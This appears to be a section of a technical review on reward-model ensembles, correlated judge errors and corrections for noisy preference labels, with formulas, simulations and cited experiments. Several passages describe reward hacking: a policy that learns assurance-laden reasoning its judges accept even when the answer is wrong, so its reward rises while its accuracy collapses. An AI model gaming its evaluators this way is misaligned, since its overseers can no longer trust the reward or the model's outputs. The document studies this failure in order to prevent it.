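Direct tests of mixed panels have been small. Afrin and Shihab used five judges from three model families to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 37% of the problems. The average of all five judges chose a correct solution for 10%, about 3 percentage points more than the average single judge. The experiment can't isolate the effect of mixing families, and Afrin and Shihab say their data support no conclusion about same-family versus mixed panels.

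Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a mixed panel of language models for long enough to see it fail. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on school mathematics problems. The panel consisted of the policy itself and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability that these four models gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct.

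Averaging made the reward smoother than when the policy was the only judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the panel accepted even when the answer was wrong. These judges were prompted language models, not reward models trained on preference labels, so errors in a shared preference dataset can't explain the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts got better results than with the panel by going back to a single judge and including the correct answer in just 1% of its prompts, which left only a slight decline in accuracy.

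## What averaging removes when reward models share errors

Averaging reward models cancels only the errors they don't share, so its benefit depends on where the errors come from. Some of a reward model's error would appear in any model trained from the same starting network on labels from the same annotators. Some comes from the particular labels in its dataset, and some comes from randomness in its training run.

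### Three sources of error

Imagine training the same pretrained network many times, sometimes with a new random seed and sometimes with a new set of labels from the same annotators. The error in one model's score for a response is then the sum of three parts:

error = common bias + label-draw error + seed error

- The common bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible datasets and seeds. It comes from the pretrained network and from habits that annotators share, such as favouring long answers.
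- The label-draw error comes from the particular comparisons and labels in one dataset, including any random flips. Its variance is the sampling variance.
- The seed error comes from the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the head.

Members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble trained on the same labels share the first two parts, so averaging their scores reduces only the seed error. Pretraining the members separately also varies part of the common bias, which helps explain why Eisenstein's pretraining-seed ensembles did better.

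The table uses invented variances of 0.3 for the common bias, 0.2 for the label-draw error and 0.5 for the seed error. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean.

| Design | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | – |
| Five models, same labels | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Five models, each with its own full set of labels | 0.44 | 0.56 |
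| Five models, each with a fifth of one set | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Giving every member its own full set of labels reduces the label-draw error too, but it takes five times as much annotation. If one dataset is divided among the five members instead, each member's label-draw error has about five times the variance, and averaging only brings it back to the level of a single model trained on the whole dataset. The result is probably worse than that, because a network trained on a fifth of the data also learns less of the true pattern. Disjoint data does make the label-draw error visible, since it now shows up as disagreement between members. Go and colleagues used disjoint data for this purpose with their compositional models.

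Resampling falls between these designs, because on average only about 63% of the members train on each comparison. Suppose a model trained on one flipped label scores a similar new response 2 points below its rival, while a model not trained on that label correctly scores it 1 point above. If all five members train on the flipped label, their average gap is −2. With resampling it is about −0.9, and with disjoint data, where only one member trains on the label, it is +0.4. Splitting the data can therefore correct for a memorized flipped label even when it doesn't reduce the average error.

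### Why seed-only ensembles might gain more from flipped labels

Coste's results seem puzzling given this split. All five reward models shared the error from the label draw, so averaging could not remove it, yet the ensembles improved the final gold score more with flipped labels than with clean ones.

One interpretation is that flipped labels also increase the seed error. Thousands of comparisons support a real pattern, so models with different seeds all learn it. A flipped label contradicts the pattern, and a network can fit it only by using an incidental feature of that pair of responses. Which feature it uses may depend on the seed. All five models would then reproduce the wrong label on the training pair, but each would repeat the mistake on different new responses, so averaging can reduce it.

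Suppose label flips raise the variance of the shared error from 0.5 to 0.7 and that of the seed error from 0.5 to 1.3. Averaging five models would lower the total error variance from 1.0 to 0.6 with clean labels, a reduction of 40%, and from 2.0 to 0.96 with flipped labels, a reduction of 52%. Averaging would therefore help more with flipped labels, even though the shared error had grown.

Two earlier results support this interpretation. The members of Coste's ensembles disagreed much more with flipped labels than with clean ones, even though only their seeds differed. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging weights weakened memorized wrong labels, as we would expect if different runs memorize them through different features. But neither experiment measured how much the shared error grew. To test the interpretation directly, one could train models at several flip rates, some with the same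 flips and others with different flips, and compare the correlations between their errors. If the interpretation is right, the correlation among models with the same flips should fall as the flip rate rises, at least when they train long enough to memorize labels.

### Effective ensemble size

The correlation between members' errors determines how many independent reward models an ensemble is worth. If each of J members has error variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

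σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The mean of m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective ensemble size:

m = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 5 members | 100 members | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces error variance as much as averaging 1.67 independent members would, and averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging 1.98. Adding a fifth member to four lowers the error variance by only 4%, which may be why Coste and colleagues saw little benefit from it.

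The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Afrin and Shihab apply it to continuous reward scores and extend it to ensembles whose members have different error variances. The formula measures the variance of the average error and does not directly measure how often the ensemble chooses the wrong response.

### Disagreement measures only unshared error

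Write each member's error as a shared part with variance C and an independent part with variance U. Afrin and Shihab show that

error variance of the mean = C + U/J

average disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

The shared part does not affect disagreement. With five members, C = 0.9 and U = 0.1, the mean has an error variance of 0.92 and the disagreement between members is 0.08. Swapping C and U lowers the error variance to 0.28 and raises the disagreement to 0.72, so the ensemble with nine times as much disagreement is much more accurate.

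No other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error either. Suppose five reward models all score a long response exactly 1 point above a short one. The long response may really be 1 point better, or the two may be equally good and every model overrates the long one by 1 point because of its length. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them can tell the cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this more generally by showing that the scores don't change if any function of the response is added to its true quality and subtracted from every model's error. Separating the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a checked answer, or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

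Outside evidence contains errors too. Researchers often use a stronger reward model as the standard of quality, but its independent errors look like an error shared by all the ensemble's members. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, but measuring it against a standard with noise variance 1 gave 1.626. Measuring the errors against two standards and taking the covariance of the results gave 0.623, but this method works only if the two standards' errors are independent. A standard that shares the ensemble's errors makes the shared error look smaller than it is.

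Disagreement could still be useful for choosing training data. Afrin and Shihab used DPO to train some policies on the prompts where their judges disagreed most and others on random prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, a separate judge scored the policies trained on high-disagreement prompts 0.023 higher, but the 95% interval (−0.023 to 0.069) was too wide to tell whether the method helped.

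### How much a search can exploit

A search for the highest score tends to find responses whose errors are large and positive. For the best of K responses, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement, meaning the selected response's score minus its true quality, is at most

√(2v log K)

Here v is the error variance of the ensemble's mean. The result leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, since it doesn't affect which response wins. It also assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

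The proof uses the fact that, for any positive t, e raised to t times the largest error is at most the sum of e raised to t times each of the K responses' errors. By the tail assumption, each term in the sum averages at most e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and minimizing this over t gives the bound.

The table applies it to members with error variance 1 and correlation 0.5, with K = 256.

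| Judges in the ensemble | Error variance of the mean | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 2.37 |

Going from one judge to five lowers the bound by 0.75, but adding another 95 lowers it by only 0.21. Five judges would reach the same bound as a hundred if the search covered 106 responses instead of 256. When errors are this correlated, searching fewer responses protects against them with far less compute than adding judges, though some good responses will be missed.

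The bound is quite loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of it. They prove a similar bound, twice as large, on the quality lost when the search misses the best available response, and the actual loss never exceeded 12% of that bound.

The assumption about tails is a greater concern with real reward models. A rare, absurdly high score barely affects the variance, but a long search may well find it. The proof covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, provided that the errors stay centred and thin-tailed at every step. Training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the reward models consistently overrate.

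### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five open reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They measured quality with a separate Llama-based reward model and had two small language models write 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. The four-member ensemble in this table combined two DeBERTa models with Gemma and Mistral. The last column shows the difference in quality between the best available response and the one selected.

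| Language model | Members | Effective size | Overstatement | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, which implies an average error correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. The true correlation could be lower, because independent mistakes by the Llama-based model would count as shared error. The ensembles reduced overstatement in the scores of selected responses by a third to a half, but reduced the quality lost in selection by only 10% to 16%. The comparison is rough, since it uses only one four-member ensemble, whose members may have been better judges than the single DeBERTa model.

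Their second audit, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, avoided this weakness by testing every possible combination of the five models. Compared with the average single model, all five together reduced overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139) on a scale where a correct solution counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining the scores. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement and weighting the models based on their error covariances each picked a correct solution for 13 of the 120 test problems, compared with 12 for the mean and 9 for the single model that did best on separate data. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

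The audits also show how hard it is to find a good standard of quality. The scores from two held-out reward models, built on Llama and Mistral, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K solutions and −0.21 on responses to open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated loss of quality was 4.0 by one standard and 7.3 by the other. The researchers could check the answers on GSM8K, but most uses of preference labels have no such check.

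Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that estimates the error variance from data instead of assuming it. With 80 pairs of GSM8K solutions, the guarantee was never tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### When averaging does converge to the true reward

A theorem published a few months earlier seems to support a more optimistic conclusion. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that optimally trades off the average score of n reward models against a KL penalty. They prove that, as n grows, its true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward itself, and that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

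The proof has two steps. First, the gap is at most a constant times the typical scoring error on responses from the original policy. Second, averaging n independent, unbiased scores shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√n.

This result differs from Afrin and Shihab's because it assumes unbiased reward models. The theorem treats the models as independent draws from a distribution whose average is exactly the true reward. Any shared bias violates this assumption, and the second step then fails because the typical error of the average approaches the size of the bias instead of zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

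They give different training runs as an example of independent draws. If the runs use the same labels and differ only in their seeds, their average score converges, as n grows, to the average over all seeds for that dataset. That average still contains the common bias and the label-draw error. With the invented variances used above, the typical error would fall from 1 for a single model to 0.77 for five and could never fall below 0.71. Collecting new labels for each run would let averaging remove the label-draw error too, but not the common bias.

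The same paper shows why the remaining error matters so much under strong optimization. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the learned score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose β = 0.1 and one member of a five-model ensemble overrates a response by 1 point. The average score is then 0.2 too high, which inflates the response's probability relative to an accurately scored one by a factor of about 7. If all five members overrate it by 1 point, the factor is about 22,000.

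### Errors shared by models from different companies

Measurements on language models suggest that combining models from different companies reduces their common bias less than developers might hope. Most of these measurements use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell when two models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. On HELM, sharing a company added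 about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models. The study sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

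Shared mistakes also distort the scores that one model gives another. When Goel and colleagues had language models judge answers without seeing the solutions, the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after they controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Training a policy on such scores would reward mistakes it shares with its judge.

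In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-size formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%.

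Judges from different families still shared errors. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key, since a wrong key makes all the good judges appear wrong together. But on items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones. Human errors also seem less correlated than the models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

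*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows that a majority vote can discard many correct answers. In this 2026 benchmark, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Averaging may still be useful when a panel does worse than its best member, because developers need reliable labels to find out which member is best. Part of the loss may also come from equal voting, which gives weaker models as much influence as stronger ones. These experiments measure right and wrong answers from general-purpose language models, whose errors may be correlated differently from those of reward models trained on preference labels.

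### A rising reward and falling accuracy

In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the mixed panel's reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell. This can happen when a policy trains for a long time against reward models that share errors.

This happened even though the panel was harder to fool than one that averages ordinary probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities has the same effect as using the geometric mean of the probabilities, which drops sharply if even one judge gives a very low probability. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68 but the geometric mean is 0.29. To keep earning a high reward, the policy had to find wrong solutions that nearly all the judges accepted.

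Earlier runs with a single judge suggest that the shared error was acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the question. When the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy first rose from about 30% to more than 90%. After much longer training, the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the answer many times, which Rentschler and Roberts attribute to this bias. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with fixed SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges, so the problem wasn't limited to a policy judging itself.

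The judges did not learn this error from a preference dataset, so it is part of the common bias, which neither new seeds nor new labels would remove. Including the correct answer in 10% of a single judge's prompts kept accuracy stable. Those answers gave the judge outside evidence about which solutions were right, which adding more judges had not provided.

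## Label errors that follow a pattern, and attempts to correct them

Some errors that reward models share come from the labels. If annotators often favour the longer response, every model trained on their labels will tend to do the same, whatever its size.

### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose that in every comparison one response is better and one is longer, and that the better response is the longer one half the time. Annotators choose by quality in 70% of cases, by length in 20%, and at random in the remaining 10%. The better response then wins 95% of the time when it is longer and 75% of the time when it is shorter.

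Now fit a logistic regression with one weight for quality and one for length, coding each difference as +1 or −1. Two weights are enough to reproduce both win rates exactly:

quality weight + length weight = log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

quality weight − length weight = log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

The quality weight is therefore 2.02 and the length weight is 0.92. If annotators instead choose at random in the 20% of cases where they would have followed length, the better response wins 85% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so the quality weight is 1.73 and the length weight is zero.

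In both datasets, 15% of the labels favour the worse response. In the first dataset, the wrong labels follow a pattern, and the model learns it.

More data would only make the estimate of the bias more precise. The length weight has a standard error of about 0.04 with 10,000 comparisons and about 0.004 with a million. Five models trained on separate sets of a million comparisons would all learn a length weight very close to 0.92, so combining their scores would not remove the bias.

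An accuracy test on similar pairs would also miss the problem. Because 2.02 is larger than 0.92, both models always score the better response higher on those pairs. The bias matters once optimization produces larger differences in length. A worse response that is three units longer than the better one scores about 0.75 higher, and a policy can keep adding length.

A developer can set the length weight in a small model to zero, much as Gaebler and colleagues changed the weight on sycophancy. A large network has no single length weight, and it can pick up length through related features such as the amount of detail.

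### Letting an ensemble check the labels

Researchers have also used ensembles to find wrong labels before training the final reward model. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), which first appeared as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and averaged this gap over the ten models. A negative average means the models on the whole favour the response the annotator rejected.

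In about 25% of the HH-RLHF training comparisons, the ten models on average scored the response the annotator preferred below the other one, although all ten had trained on those labels. In one of these comparisons, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of practical advice, and the average score gap was −5.86.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500. The two agreed on 95.6% of comparisons in the group with the highest average gap, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 16.4% in the lowest group. Reward models trained only on the lowest fifth of the training data did worse than chance on the validation set. When the researchers flipped the labels in that fifth, models trained on it did about as well as models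 trained on ordinary data.

The last result is not very surprising, because the ensemble picked out comparisons whose labels contradicted its predictions, and flipping those labels made them match. The result confirms that the ensemble had learned what annotators usually prefer, which isn't always correct.

Wang and colleagues tried two main treatments for doubtful labels. One flips the labels with the lowest average gaps, typically the bottom 10%. The other softens every label by replacing it with σ(average gap), the probability that the ensemble assigns to the annotator's choice. For the reply about studying, this probability is 0.003, so the softened label is almost a flipped one. A model trained on softened labels has the lowest loss when its gaps equal the ensemble's average gaps. Softening therefore trains one model to copy the average of ten, including the errors they share.

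Both treatments made training more stable. An ordinary reward model based on Llama 2 reached its best accuracy after about 4,500 steps and then got clearly worse, even on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, whereas the treated models showed no such decline. Wang and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their responses with those of a policy trained in the usual way, using 100 test examples for each task. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

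| Treatment of doubtful labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 66 to 10 | 20 to 20 | 53 to 42 |
| Softened | 69 to 7 | 24 to 16 | 64 to 28 |

The improvement in harmlessness is large, but the results for helpfulness could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts may be especially noisy. Responses also grew longer, from an average of 338 tokens on the Arena-Hard benchmark to 364 with flipping and 386 with softening. If GPT-4 rates longer responses higher, as many annotators do, length may explain some of the apparent improvement.

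An ensemble can't detect a wrong label that its members have memorized, because they all score the annotator's choice higher. It can catch label errors only if its members stop training before they fit those errors. Steele's adapter-based detector similarly depends on a difference in how far two models have memorized the data. A safer design would score each comparison only with models that had not trained on it. If each of ten models trained on its own random resample, three to four on average would be available for each comparison.

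Errors that follow a pattern can make the check fail even without memorization. In the first dataset above, the models score the better response higher in every pair, so they contradict all the wrong labels, and flipping those labels would reduce the error rate from 15% to zero. But if annotators follow length in 50% of cases, follow quality in 40%, and choose at random in 10%, they pick a better but shorter response only 45% of the time, so the models score the longer response higher. Flipping every label the models contradict would then raise the error rate from 30% to 50%, and all the labels would favour the longer response.

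The check therefore strengthens whichever tendency is most common in a given type of comparison. Both cases could occur in one dataset, for instance if annotators judge everyday advice well but rely on length when a question is technical.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flips are random and developers know how common they are, they can correct the loss without looking for individual errors. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, write the average gradient on noisy labels as a mixture, with weight 1 − ε on the gradient for the correct label and weight ε on the gradient for its reverse. Undoing this mixture gives a corrected loss:

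((1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)) / (1 − 2ε)

Here g is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) is the ordinary log loss. The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO, and others call its method rDPO.

Ordinary training uses a target of 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. The corrected loss moves these targets further apart, to (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε). The last column below shows how much this increases the variance of the gradient on a pair of nearly equal quality.

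| Flip rate | Target if the label favours A | Target if the label favours B | Variance relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 3 | −2 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 |

At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible.

The correction can also make memorization worse. For the log loss, it amounts to subtracting εg/(1 − 2ε) from the ordinary loss, where g is the gap in the direction of the label. At ε = 0.25, each one-point increase in g lowers the loss by at least half a point, and the loss can keep falling without limit. A network flexible enough to fit each label separately will therefore widen its gaps even faster than under ordinary training, including on pairs whose labels are wrong. The correction suits models with few weights, or brief training.

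Christiano's loss avoids this problem. For one label it is −log((1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)), which stays between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε however large the gap g becomes.

Both methods assume the same flip rate for every comparison, which can go wrong when the rate varies, as in the length example. Correcting for the average flip rate of 15% turns the win rate of 75% into 86% and the win rate of 95% into 114%. No weights can produce a win rate above 100%, so training keeps increasing both weights. The quality weight stays 1.79 above the length weight as both grow, so length ends up counting almost as much as quality.

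In the coin-toss dataset, the same correction turns 85% into 100%, and only the quality weight keeps growing. This is correct because the better response would always win if there were no errors. To get the same result in the first dataset, a developer would need a flip rate of 5% when the better response is longer and 25% when it is shorter, and anyone who knew those rates would already know about the bias.

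Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested several such losses by training Llama 2 policies on AlpacaFarm comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO reached a gold score of 2.66, rDPO reached 3.30, and cDPO, which softens every label by the same amount, reached 3.18. The difference between rDPO and cDPO is about as large as the variation between runs. Since they score similarly even though cDPO shrinks the reward gaps and rDPO enlarges them, restoring the original gaps probably explains little of the improvement.

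ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, doesn't require a known flip rate. It alternates between training the policy and filtering out comparisons whose labels look wrong. Its loss includes a bounded term, σ(−g). Because σ(−g) and σ(g) add up to 1, random flips at rate ε change the average of this term to (1 − 2ε)σ(−g) + ε, which is smallest for the same policy as without flips. This argument also depends on a uniform flip rate. If a bias determines most of the labels for some type of comparison, the filter is likely to remove the correct labels.

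### Random and patterned noise in recent experiments

Four papers from 2026 test the effects of different kinds of noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* and Aouad's scaling study train reward models. PORT and *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) train the policy directly, using DPO or similar losses. Only Cho and colleagues test errors that depend on a visible feature of the responses.

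The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* learn from graded labels that run from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). In one test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level with equal probability. In another, they replaced labels with a level drawn at random. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
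|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The one-level shifts go in both directions at random, so they are not a systematic bias, although the paper calls them systematic noise and concludes that the model absorbs systematic biases. They also never reverse a preference, because a label of 1 can only become 0 or 2. It is therefore unsurprising that the model did as well with every label shifted as with none. The paper also says that performance with 25% random labels matched the clean baseline, although accuracy fell by 0.039. That drop may be due to chance, since the results for shifted labels vary by about as much without a consistent trend.

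In the study by Aouad and colleagues, reversing 33.6% of the labels, with close pairs reversed most often, barely changed the shape of the scaling curve. For the smallest reward model (0.6 billion parameters), a curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. A curve in log M fitted the noisy results slightly better, at 95.4%. The noise could still have done harm by lowering the whole curve. Aouad and colleagues suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

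Zhu, Wei and colleagues compared uniform flips with flips that are more likely on close pairs, both at a noise level of 40%. The table gives the share of the policy's responses that a safety classifier accepted. Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO, reduces the influence of comparisons with a high loss. PORT works on individual tokens and reduces the influence of positions where the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response's token than to the preferred one's.

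| Method | Uniform flips | Flips on close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| PORT | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Both robust methods helped less when the flips fell on close pairs. This makes sense if they work by discounting labels that contradict what the policy has already learned. A reversed label on a close pair contradicts it much less than one on a clear pair, so it is harder to distinguish from other labels.

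The theory behind PORT also suggests that discounting helps only after some training. With uniform flips, a small amount of reweighting reduces the bias in the gradient if ε is greater than the average probability the model gives the wrong order. An untrained model gives the wrong order a probability of one half, so discounting initially removes more good information than bad. It becomes useful once the model separates most clean pairs well and the flipped labels produce a growing share of the gradient.

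Cho and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that depend on response length. The length-dependent flips made the data favour shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF. Their method, GAPO, moves the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average preference gap in a batch. It then gives less weight in training to the comparisons whose gaps shrink most. The table shows how often the trained policy's implied reward ranked test pairs correctly.

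| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

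At the same flip rate, patterned errors reduced accuracy far more than random ones. Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowered Dr. DPO's accuracy by 2 percentage points, while reversing 20% by length lowered it by 17, to chance level. With length-based flips of 20% or more, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, which makes no allowance for noise. Dr. DPO probably learned the preference for short responses and then discounted the correct labels that contradicted it, just as an ensemble's votes can overrule correct labels. Ordinary DPO's accuracy with length-based flips was lowest at 10%, so the individual figures must contain a fair amount of random variation.

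GAPO held up better, but when 40% of labels were flipped by length, it was no more accurate than DPO. GAPO also detects errors only weakly. In a test with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of labels were flipped in the fifth of comparisons it weighted least, compared with 16.9% in the fifth it weighted most, so most of the comparisons it discounted had correct labels.

None of the four papers tests an ensemble of reward models on length-based flips. The closest evidence comes from Gaebler and colleagues, whose neural reward models learned a gender stereotype from reversed labels and passed it on to the policy.

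### Disagreement that isn't error

All of these methods assume that a correct label exists, but most of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues examined came from taste or unclear prompts. If a minority of annotators prefers short answers, a noise filter cannot distinguish their labels from a series of mistakes.

*Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as an annotator's values. It proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning combines people's preferences like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

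Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The annotators make no mistakes, and each pair appears equally often in the data.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B has the highest average. Everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 40% of the annotators rank A last. If a developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, A wins both of its comparisons and moves into first place. This discards the minority's labels, which were the only evidence that many people find A unacceptable.

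If developers checked the labels with an ensemble, every member would score B about 0.3 points above A, so the ensemble would flag the labels that prefer A as doubtful, even though 60% of annotators preferred A. Whether A or B is better depends on how much weight the minority's strong objection should have. Developers who treat either group's labels as noise answer that question without considering it.

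An ensemble's variance wouldn't reveal the division either, because with enough data every member learns the same average of the two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a single model to predict a range of scores for each response. They tested this on HH-RLHF, which combines labels from people who judged helpfulness with labels from people who judged harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't mark which labels were which. The predicted range is wide for responses that score well on helpfulness but terribly on harmlessness, as a detailed answer to a dangerous request can. Judging responses by the lower end of the range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

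A wide range could still reflect either differences in values or carelessness, since both produce conflicting labels. Developers could learn more by recording who gave each label and showing some comparisons to the same person twice. Someone who clicked the wrong button will usually choose differently the second time, while someone who prefers the short answer will probably choose it again.
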